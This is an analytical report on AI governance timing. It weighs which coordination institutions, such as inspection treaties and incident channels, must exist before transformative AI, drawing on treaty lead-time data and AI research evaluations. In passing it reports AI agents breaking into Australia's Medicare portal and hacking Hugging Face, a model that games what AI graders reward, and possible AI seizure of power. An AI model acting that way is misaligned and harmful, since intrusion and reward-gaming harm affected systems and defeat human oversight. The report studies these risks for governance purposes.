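# Which coordination institutions must be built before transformative AI, and which can wait

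## What coordination institutions are and what exists in December 2026

A coordination institution is a lasting set of rules, bodies or procedures that lets separate parties act together. Treaties are the best-known kind, but standards bodies, inspection agencies, tribunals and voting procedures also count. Since about 2023, governments, the United Nations and the largest AI companies have set up many such institutions for AI, most of which are weak. This report is about which institutions have to be working before AI transforms the world, and which can wait until better AI can help design them.

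Timing matters because acting too early and waiting too long both carry risks. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), a review essay on global AI governance, restates a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Acting on a technology is easy early on, but nobody yet knows what the technology will do. By the time the risks are clearer, acting on them is harder. The UN's scientific panel on AI described a more severe form of the problem in July 2026. According to the announcement of its report (United Nations, 2026), policymakers need evidence, but clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed.

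In a small example from Australia, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) belonging to OpenAI broke into the portal of Medicare, the country's public health system, in June 2026. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August, told the Australian government on 10 September, and sent the notice to a public mailbox. An agreed definition of a reportable incident, a reporting deadline, and a monitored address would have helped. Drafting such a rule might take a week, but getting rival companies and several governments to accept it takes much longer, and it had to be in place before the intrusion to be useful. The same delay would matter far more with a system able to do lasting damage in days.

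### Terms

*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition concerns effects, so AI can qualify without thinking like a person or outdoing people at everything.

An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI speeds up AI research and other research so much that decades of progress happen in a few years. Transformative AI could arrive without one and spread through the economy over twenty or thirty years, which would give institutions time to adapt. The case for building institutions early depends heavily on the chance that change will be faster.

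*Lead time* is the time from the first serious proposal of an institution to the day it does its job. The UN panel is an example. An advisory body to the Secretary-General published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits that report with helping to bring the panel about. The panel released its first findings in July 2026, which makes a lead time of about 22 months for a body that has no power over anyone. The lead time would be longer if counted from earlier proposals. Hickok and colleagues mention that their own organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had suggested such a panel while the advisory body was still at work.

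### The jobs such institutions do

Some institutions set limits. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Others check compliance, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, measure the material there and compare the result with the state's own accounts.

Technical rules get less attention but are important. The International Organization for Standardization set standard dimensions for shipping containers, so a crane in Rotterdam can lift a box packed in Shanghai. States can take disputes, such as where a border runs, to the International Court of Justice in The Hague for a ruling. Other arrangements are meant to stop accidents from turning into disputes, such as the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963.

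The last job is reaching joint decisions when the parties have no settled view and need a procedure to produce one. The UN Security Council, for example, adopts a resolution if at least nine of its fifteen members vote for it and no permanent member vetoes it.

These jobs depend on each other. A limit relies on trust unless someone checks compliance, and an inspector can check very little until someone has settled what to measure and how. It therefore helps to ask whether a given institution places a legal duty on anyone, allows outside inspection, or only gives people a place to talk.

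### What exists for AI

| Institution | Date | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Created 2025 | Reports on evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | First met July 2026 | Discusses |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open for signature since September 2024 | Binds states that ratify it; no inspectors |
| Network of national AI safety institutes | First met November 2024 | Shares research and testing methods |
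| AI summits | Since November 2023 | Discuss; voluntary declarations |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreed September 2026 | Discusses; passes warnings |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China proposed it in July 2025 | As proposed, discusses and shares technology |
| White House commitment by AI companies | September 2026 | Voluntary; auditors report to company boards |

**The United Nations.** The General Assembly created the scientific panel on AI through resolution 79/325, according to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel's forty members serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments and companies. Its preliminary report of 1 July 2026 covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its economic and security effects, and its first full report is due in 2027. Yoshua Bengio, one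 of the two co-chairs, said at the release that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. UN India's *AI explained* describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". The panel can still help with coordination, since governments that distrust each other's experts may accept a common set of facts. It can also publish short briefs between its yearly reports.

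The Global Dialogue is where governments are supposed to discuss those facts. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and beSpacific's *UN* lists the second meeting for May 2027 in New York. UN News (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres had told governments "do not wait" at the launch of the panel's report. At the Geneva meeting, he announced a child-safety pledge, a network for building AI skills in poorer countries, a global fund and an initiative on environmental transparency. None of these limits what an AI developer may build, though all may be worthwhile.

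At the UN General Assembly in September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, as Aguirre reported in *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter limits. The UN has also hosted separate talks on autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

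**The Council of Europe convention.** The only treaty on the list comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. It covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It binds only states that ratify it, or formally consent after signing, and those states then report to one another on what they have done. It excludes national defence and most research on unreleased systems, and it lets states exempt work that protects national security. China took no part in the negotiations. The convention may do real good by protecting citizens from careless public agencies, but it does very little to address a race between leading developers.

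**Summits and safety institutes.** Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and several governments then founded institutes to study and test advanced models. The institutes formed a network, which first met in San Francisco a year later. Most of them test a company's models only with its consent. Within two years, Chesterman writes, the British and American institutes had new names and the 2025 summit in Paris had replaced "safety" in its title with "action"; many who attended thought it closer to a trade show. India hosted the following summit in February 2026. The institutes kept much of their expertise, which probably matters more than their names. Still, a change of government was enough to change the American institute's mission, and no treaty prevented this.

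**The United States and China.** In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council on an "AI Dialogue". The American name is misleading, because the dialogue is about AI in general. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but, as Görgen points out, the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI.

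It is hard to tell how much of this works yet. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides would share methods for testing models and warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but BigGo is a news aggregator, and the phrase means little without a text specifying what the guardrails forbid. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal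 closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they still disagreed on AI chips and export controls.

**China's proposed organisation.** Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely seat. The proposal stresses access to AI for developing countries and common ground on rules, but does not include inspection. It matters for timing mainly because China and the United States back different venues, which makes either venue less likely to become the place where both countries accept limits.

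**The companies' White House commitment.** On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". It followed a summer of incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the largest platform for open AI models, during a test. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes four points, which centre on internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and on outside audits reported to an independent board-level committee. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the commitment "a start". The White House announced no means of enforcement.

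On paper this comes closer to inspection than anything else in the table, since an outsider would examine a company's controls. But according to Görgen, Zuckerberg explained that the committee is each company's own board, and no public authority receives the auditors' reports. A board may well act on a bad audit. The weak point is that competitors deciding whether to slow down never see the report, and neither do foreign governments. Three of the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (through DeepMind), are also planning their own standards body, to launch by early 2027.

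So one of the eight can bind states in law, and none can send an inspector into a laboratory or data centre on behalf of anyone outside the company. Regional law goes further in places. The European Union's AI Act binds companies that sell into the EU market, and technical standards are meant to supply much of the detail. Worldwide, Chesterman's description of the response as "overwhelmingly non-binding" is fair. He also cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 countries belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, and that a hundred or more countries belonged to none.

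Chesterman's explanation is that proposals for global AI governance tend to describe what "we" should do without identifying who has both the power to build an institution and a reason to. States control markets, infrastructure and key supplies, while a handful of companies decide what to build and when to release it. An institution that includes only one of these groups will have trouble delivering what it promises, and including both usually means it takes longer to set up.

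### When transformative AI might arrive

How long these institutions can take to build depends on when transformative AI arrives, which nobody knows. Two views from November 2026 show how widely informed people disagree about the date.

Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's advance in mathematics was a major reason for the change. It is a good reason only up to a point, because a computer can check a proof, and progress may be slower in fields where checking an answer takes a long experiment or a judgement call.

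The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

The two are forecasting slightly different events, neither of which is transformative AI as defined above. Full automation is a stricter test than change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so someone who agrees with Erdil could still expect transformative AI some years before 2040. The real disagreement may be smaller than the ten years between 2030 and 2040, though probably not by much.

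If serious work on a new body began in December 2026 and took as long as the UN panel did, the body would produce its first results around October 2028, just within Patel's couple of years. A body that needed ten years would arrive after Patel's dates but before Erdil's median. Ten years would still be risky on Erdil's view, because the same forecast gives about a one in five chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, when an institution begun today would have had only two years to prepare.

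## When the design of an institution can be left to future AI

Deferral means leaving the design of an institution until more capable AI can help. Many people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, support deferral and have serious reasons for doing so. It can still look like negligence when institutions take years to build.

### The case for waiting

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets out, and then disputes, an argument that preparing institutions in advance achieves nothing, so the effort should go into alignment. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue. According to the argument, if developers build a superintelligence and fail to align it, the system will take control, and any tribunal or standards body that people set up beforehand will make no difference. If developers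 succeed, people can ask the system to design the tribunal, and it will do a better job than any committee sitting in 2026.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some kinds of work, such as drug discovery. If AI is about to speed up the search for new drugs enormously, a chemist who screens more candidates by hand today helps patients only until the AI arrives. After that, the AI's results will far exceed the chemist's.

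Their own estimates suggest how far AI's work could exceed what people do beforehand. They estimate that developers get about ten times as much work from the same computing power each year, and that the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these make AI's research effort grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. If AI's effort matched humanity's and kept growing at that rate, a year later AI would put in a year's worth of human research effort every two weeks. The estimates date from March 2025, and much research has to wait for slow experiments. But even with much slower growth, two years' work by a small drafting team would be trivial by comparison.

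Better AI might also change which institutions are possible. Negotiators often miss a deal because reaching it would mean revealing a secret that weakens their bargaining position. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI delegates could bargain with knowledge of both sides' secrets, output only the agreed deal and delete the rest. They also expect monitoring methods that protect privacy, which could help states verify a ban on biological weapons. An inspection treaty drafted in 2027 would have to rely on human inspectors and on access rights that governments are reluctant to grant. By 2031 a treaty might need far less of both, and its drafters would know more about what AI can do, which addresses the half of Collingridge's dilemma that concerns lack of early knowledge. Waiting also saves diplomats' limited time and avoids early mistakes that can be hard to undo.

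There is a good case for leaving some institutions to future AI, but it fails as a general rule because it considers only whether superintelligence turns out aligned or misaligned. First, institutions can change the odds of alignment. An agreement that lets rival developers slow down together, or an inspector who catches a dangerous model in time, could make alignment more likely, so such institutions are part of the effort that supporters of deferral want to put first. Second, an aligned system might faithfully serve only one company or government, and other people may never get to ask it to design a tribunal. Third, a lot can happen before superintelligence exists.

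### Where waiting fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main objection concerns this earlier period. AI that distorts public debate may well arrive before AI that can competently govern such systems. Powerful people in a government or an AI company could also use AI of intermediate ability to seize complete control of a country. A later, stronger AI might know how to restore the balance, but the people who had seized power would control that AI too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before the danger of AI seizing power for itself, because seizing power is easier for an AI with willing human helpers who are already powerful. That seems right, though how much earlier it comes depends on how well companies and governments guard against their own insiders. The Medicare intrusion, which didn't involve superintelligence, is a mild example of a need that arose early.

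Some problems have to be addressed well before they arise, because the chance to address them will pass. States are now setting norms on autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how many drones they build years from now. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant one has stayed almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, so a new one could still apply during an intelligence explosion. Deals to share power are another example, because they are easiest to make before anyone knows who will end up with the most power.

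Institutions also take time to build. Negotiating a treaty can take years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would necessarily make it much faster. They imagine the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Because human thought would not speed up to match, they compare this to a century of technological change at the normal pace in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A finance minister with a superb AI adviser might still need a week to understand the advice and a month to win over the cabinet, and would have to keep their seat in parliament until the vote.

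Learning also takes time. Officials who first hear of an intelligence explosion when it begins will have trouble following even good advice about it. Many will already be in their jobs by then, because political terms and chief executives' tenures usually last years.

The remaining obstacle is getting AI's help to the people who need it. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that rules on procurement and data privacy made it hard for American and British civil servants in sensitive areas to use the most powerful models available to the public. Officials may also distrust a new AI adviser or dislike its advice. They can already consult impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for loyalty or personal acquaintance instead. Governments can shorten the delay by changing their buying rules, training staff and setting up secure systems now, and researchers can start collecting the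 data that a specialised AI adviser would need. In an intelligence explosion, getting this help even a few months sooner could be very valuable.

MacAskill and Moorhouse still leave some preparation for later. They expect nanotechnology, and technology that shapes people's preferences, to come late in the period of rapid change, so they see limited value in preparing for either now, beyond having a few people develop expertise. They also describe a way to postpone deciding how to govern space. States could agree that nobody sends settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, which would give them time to work out the rules with AI's help. This temporary ban would be easier to draft than a full legal order for space, but states would have to agree on it before any probes leave.

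### A test for when waiting is safe

These conditions are all about dates, so one inequality can hold most of them. It is an illustration, and the dates below are invented. Deferral is safe only if

**A + D + L1 ≤ N**

where

- **A** is the date when AI can give useful help with the institution;
- **D** is the delay before decision-makers use that help;
- **L1** is the lead time of the institution with AI's help;
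- **N** is the date by which the institution has to be working.

If a need arises before AI can help, N falls before A, and the plan fails however quickly the later steps go. If the chance to agree ends before the need arises, N must be the date that chance ends. Slow ratification lengthens L1. Restrictions on access can delay A, and officials who distrust the system or cannot use it lengthen D. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, because an institution could be ready on time and still be bad.

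Suppose an inspection agreement has to be working by the start of 2030. AI becomes good enough to help at the start of 2028, governments begin using it half a year later, and with its help they need two years to build the institution. It is ready in the middle of 2030, six months late. Without AI, the same job would take 4.5 years (the next section explains this figure), so governments would have had to begin in the middle of 2025, which has already passed as of December 2026.

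Small changes to the inputs reverse the answer.

| Change to the example | Institution ready | Compared with the need |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mid-2030 | 6 months late |
| AI can help a year sooner (A = start of 2027) | Mid-2029 | 6 months early |
| Building takes one year with AI (L1 = 1) | Mid-2029 | 6 months early |
| Governments take 18 months to use AI (D = 1.5) | Mid-2031 | 18 months late |
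| The need comes two years later (N = start of 2032) | Mid-2030 | 18 months early |
| AI's help and the need both come a year sooner | Mid-2029 | 6 months late |

Waiting can be the better choice even when it fails the test. Governments that began in January 2027 and never used AI would finish in the middle of 2031, a year after governments that did nothing until AI could help. If those were the only two choices, waiting would be better, despite six months of exposure.

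The last row of the table is the most useful one for the argument over when transformative AI will arrive. Moving A and N by the same amount doesn't change the result, because the test depends on the gap between them. In the example the gap is two years, while D and L1 add up to two and a half. Someone who expects a longer wait, as Ege Erdil does, could put AI's help (A) at 2038 and the need (N) at 2040, and a deferred institution would still be six months late. But deferral would be less necessary, because governments would have time to build the institution without AI if they started by mid-2035.

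An intelligence explosion would probably narrow the gap, because the advance that produces a capable adviser may also produce the danger the adviser should help with, perhaps within months. D and L1 would shrink much less, since parliaments and courts would keep to most of their usual schedules. Slow progress would favour deferral more if it gave governments several years with a good adviser before they faced the worst problems.

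Governments could also start now and bring in AI when it is ready. If they begin in January 2027, they will have done 18 months of a 54-month job, or one third, by the middle of 2028, when they can use AI's help. With AI the whole job would take two years, so the remaining two thirds would take 16 months. They would finish at the end of October 2029, two months before the original deadline, which the other two plans miss.

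That calculation relies on AI speeding up every part of the work equally, which it almost certainly will not. Governments gain very little if they spend the first 18 months on a draft that AI could later produce in an afternoon, but they may gain more than the calculation suggests if they spend that time persuading a reluctant parliament. An early start is therefore most useful for the parts of the job that AI will speed up least.

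N is also uncertain. Suppose it is equally likely to be the start of 2029, 2030, 2031 or 2032. Governments would then be on time in two of the four cases if they wait for AI, three if they start now and add AI later, and one if they start now without AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much preparation costs little if the intelligence explosion never comes, and compare it to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire. The comparison fits research, training and contingency drafts better than a binding treaty, because a bad treaty may bind states for decades.

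### Whether anyone can check the advice

In the worked example, AI starts to help on a single date. In practice, someone has to be able to tell that the help is good, which is much easier for some tasks than for others.

Mathematics is the easy case. A proof checker is a program that checks each step of a formal proof and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. A mathematician who uses one does not need to trust the AI that wrote the proof, or even understand how it found the argument. Someone must still confirm that the theorem in the file is the one people care about, but that is a much smaller job.

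Computers can check some parts of an institution's design. Once people have agreed on the assumptions, a computer can establish whether a voting rule would ever let three countries block the other forty, or how often a given schedule of random inspections would catch a cheat. It can also search a long treaty for clauses that contradict each other. But the success of most institutions depends on other things, such as whether the Senate will ratify a treaty, whether an inspector will report a violation by a country that pays a fifth of the budget, and whether a government will obey a ruling it hates. The answers come years later, and nobody can rerun history with a different treaty to see whether it would have done better.

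Two recent tests of research ability show how uneven AI is across this divide. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Each run ended after 40 hours of computing on an advanced chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts worked on the same problems, at least two on each, and the best expert attempt at each problem set the standard. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched that standard with less than half the computing power (an estimated 2.3-fold advantage, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and an average run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have improved more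 steadily, with a doubling time of more than a year.

Each TasteVal problem has a score that shows whether the work succeeded. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, a judgement that has no such score. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Groups of four experienced researchers rated them separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which the raters were strongly confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it is hard to distinguish from chance. Almost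 all the other models did no better than chance.

Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could match human researchers.

This test is too weak to show that AI has poor judgement. Its answer key consists of researchers' opinions about which proposed experiments were worth doing. Nobody carried out the experiments to check, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. Unlike the models, the researchers also discussed each proposal with a colleague. Before those discussions, their estimated agreement with one another was only 53%. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on the 74 comparisons between proposals that answered different questions. The more worrying result is that experienced people needed discussion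 and heavy filtering before they agreed reliably enough to produce a usable answer key. A government weighing rival designs for a treaty cannot throw out the cases on which its advisers disagree.

Political economy, the study of how political and economic institutions affect each other, is closer to institutional design. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI's work with the published research of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones, but mostly failed to choose better questions. If institutional design follows the same pattern, AI will be able to improve a treaty whose purpose is already settled sooner than it can identify which treaty the parties should pursue. A comparison with one scholar is weak evidence for this, but it is consistent with the other results.

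These findings have only limited relevance to the design of institutions. A research proposal has no opponents, but every party to a treaty wants something different, and part of the work is deciding whose wishes count. TasteVal is probably most relevant to the technical parts of an institution, such as a method for measuring how much computing power a data centre uses, because engineers can test whether such a method works. TASTE has some slight relevance to the other parts, since it gives a reason to expect AI to help with broad design questions later than with measurable ones, but it gives little idea of how much later.

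When nobody can check an AI's advice, its errors are also more likely to go unnoticed. Anthropic, describing its own automated alignment researchers, cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets its errors through. A model might also learn to produce whatever its judges like. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what its user wanted, and is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly. That is one user's verdict on one model, but a model with these faults might write a treaty that reads well and fails in its first crisis.

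Human advice has the same defect. No one could prove in advance that the IAEA would work, and governments set it up anyway. It would be unfair to demand proof only from AI, so its advice should be compared with that of the advisers governments actually have, and a good AI may well give better advice. But a dozen governments that consult the same model may all make the same mistake, whereas human advisers make different ones.

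MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an AI could build trust by making forecasts that people later score. A good record might give people reason to consider its advice on questions that nobody can score. But building that record takes time, since a forecast about whether a state will ratify a treaty within two years can take two years to score. Half a year for D may therefore be reasonable for help that people can check, such as finding contradictions in a draft, but too short for advice on whether to create an inspection body.

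### Who gets the help

A government also needs access to the AI. On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to put the company's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order shut out foreign governments as well as foreign companies and individuals. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that it applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

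Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government cited national security as its reason for the order but did not publish it. Export-control law normally governs the transfer of sensitive technology. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to use that law to decide who may use a model.

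Selected American organisations regained access to Mythos first, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had restored access to Fable 5 worldwide. Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. To end the dispute, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access to its models. This early access may make good sense for security, but it also gives the US government a longer head start over everyone else.

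The speed of the cutoff is what matters for deferral, even though eighteen days would barely change the worked example and a government may have sound reasons to keep a dangerous model away from some users. A foreign ministry that relied on Fable 5 in the middle of a negotiation would have lost its adviser on a Friday, by order of a government that might be the other party to the negotiation. After June 2026, a careful ministry would want a second adviser that the US government could not switch off. American officials also had access problems, because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic for the government's own use.

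A treaty needs the consent of several governments, so A and D should be the values for the last essential party to get help it trusts. China would have some help from its own AI developers, but its negotiators might still fall behind, and they would have good reason to distrust a text drafted by an American model. A promise to keep advisers available to all sides during the talks would help, but governments would have to agree on it before the talks began. If Beijing got comparable help at the start of 2029, a year after Washington, the inspection agreement in the example would be ready in the middle of 2031, the same time as if governments had started in January 2027 and used no AI.

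## How long institutions take to build and which stages AI could shorten

In the worked example, governments needed 4.5 years to build an inspection agreement without AI and two years with it. The 4.5-year figure comes from past treaties, but the two-year figure was a guess. Whether that guess is reasonable depends on how much time each stage takes.

Setting up a treaty body takes eight stages. First, someone gets the problem onto governments' agenda. Governments then agree on a mandate, which authorises officials to negotiate a text, often by a deadline. The officials negotiate, and governments that accept the result sign it. Each state then ratifies the treaty, usually after a vote in its parliament, and the treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. The new body hires and trains staff, who then carry out their first real work, such as an inspection. Stages can overlap,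 and governments can skip ratification by making an informal agreement, which is easier to abandon.

Most statistics cover only one or two of these stages, and the choice of start date can change the answer by decades. Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns on intellectual property, found in about 2010 that negotiators generally agreed the text of a treaty in less than four years, and often in less than two. It counted only successful negotiations. It also had a reason to prefer short figures, because it wanted a treaty on access to books for people with disabilities and American officials were objecting that treaties take too long. It listed the Patent Law Treaty of 2000 as taking one to two years by counting from 1998, although the UN's intellectual property agency had proposed such a treaty in 1983.

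The treaty on access to books has a similar history. An expert suggested it in 1985, three governments proposed a text in 2009, and it entered into force in 2016. Its lead time was therefore thirty-one years if counted from the suggestion, or seven if counted from the proposed text.

### Guest's forecast

In 2023 the researcher Oliver Guest estimated how long the United States and China would need to agree on rules for dangerous training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. Guest began by weighting five groups of past agreements.

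| Group of agreements | Weight | Mean years | Period measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 | Start of formal talks to signature |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | Start of formal talks to signature |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements of richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force of the safeguards agreement |
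| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | First written proposal to signature |

The weighted average is

**0.1 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 2.9 + 0.3 × 3.2 ≈ 4.5 years**

The safeguards agreements, under which states admit IAEA inspectors, account for 1.9 of those years. Without them, the average falls to 3.3. They are the only group timed until the agreement has legal force, which an inspection body for AI would also need, though there is a case for excluding them because many of these countries probably felt no urgency. The other four groups are timed only until signature, so 4.5 years was an optimistic figure for an inspection agreement that has to be working.

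The last two groups also overlap, because the security agreements are a subset of the larger group. Both come from the data behind Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, which covers 168 agreements. More seriously, the table includes only talks that ended in a signed agreement, so the average leaves out those that collapsed. A government deciding whether to start negotiating should expect a longer wait than these figures suggest, and may get no agreement.

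Guest then adjusted for what might be different about AI. The forecast starts from a *risk awareness moment*, Guest's term for the point after which concern about extreme AI risk makes drastic measures politically possible. Frightened governments should negotiate faster than usual, but they might also stall while they learn which precautions work. Guest's best guess was about four years from that moment to a signed agreement, with a 90% interval of two to eight years.

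That forecast applies only if governments respond to the alarm by seeking an agreement. Guest put the chance of serious negotiations at about 40%, even with determined lobbying and alarm among officials and the public in both countries. That estimate combines a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would settle on what they wanted with a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow. If the risk awareness moment came at the start of 2027 and both sides sought an agreement, the central estimate for signature would be the start of 2031, with an interval from 2029 to 2035.

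Guest gave a 70% chance that the agreement would be in force, or that countries would mostly be following it, within six months of signing. Past treaties support this part of the forecast less than any other part.

### What makes talks longer

Trade talks provide better data because there are so many of them. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. The talks lasted 28 months on average, from the announcement that they would begin to the announcement of a deal. To find out what slowed them down, Moser and Rose estimated the rate at which unfinished talks reach a deal:

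**h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)**

Here h₀(t) is a baseline rate after t days, each x is a feature of the talks, and each β measures how much that feature changes the rate. For the logarithm of the number of parties, β is −0.642, so doubling the number of parties multiplies the rate by 2^−0.642, or about 0.64. The rate roughly halves if the parties come from different world regions. Richer countries and those more open to trade finish sooner. Neither adding services to an agreement on goods nor the size of the countries made a detectable difference.

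World trade rounds have also taken longer as the number of participants has grown. The 1947 round had 23 participants and took six months. The Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91 months, and the Doha Round, which began in 2001 with more than 150, was still unfinished after ten years. Moser and Rose acknowledge that a handful of rounds is little to generalise from. The later rounds also took on harder subjects, so the number of participants may not fully explain why they took longer.

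Talks between Washington and Beijing would avoid the difficulty of negotiating among many countries, but 28 months still looks optimistic. Each side in a trade deal can usually see what it gains, and can check at the border whether the other has cut its tariffs. A country that agrees to slow its AI development gives up something valuable, and may be unable to observe whether the other country has slowed down too.

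Negotiators control one cause of delay, the length of the agreement itself. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) found that bargaining over agreements with no end date lasted twice as long as bargaining over agreements that expire or are otherwise short-term. Governments have reason to argue harder over terms that may last forever, though part of the difference may come from the subjects they choose for short agreements.

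### From signature to legal force

KEI listed how long 50 treaties took to go from an agreed text to entry into force. The median was 3.6 years for intellectual property treaties and a little under two years for the rest. The UN climate convention of 1992 took less than two years, while one of the two main human-rights covenants took nine.

Individual states usually take longer to join a treaty than the treaty takes to enter into force. Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, measured how long each European country took to become bound by 61 environmental treaties after negotiators adopted the texts. The average was 4.2 years, and an earlier study of 33 international environmental agreements had found 5.8. These figures are higher than KEI's partly because a treaty enters into force as soon as a set number of states have joined, and the quickest states fill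 those places. An agreement to slow down AI development would need particular states, above all the United States and China, so the time an individual country takes is the better guide.

Winfried Lang, an Austrian ambassador, gave Korula four reasons for the delays: red tape, public indifference, industry opposition, and political or economic change since the talks ended. Some states never ratify. Twenty-five of the states that signed the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty have yet to ratify it, according to current UN records.

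In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues found little evidence that vague or intrusive terms explain why some states sign arms-control treaties but do not ratify them. Across 128 agreements, the share of signatories that failed to ratify had no statistically significant relationship with the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of compliance and dispute procedures, or whether the treaty was bilateral or multilateral. If anything, the share was slightly smaller for treaties with more verification.

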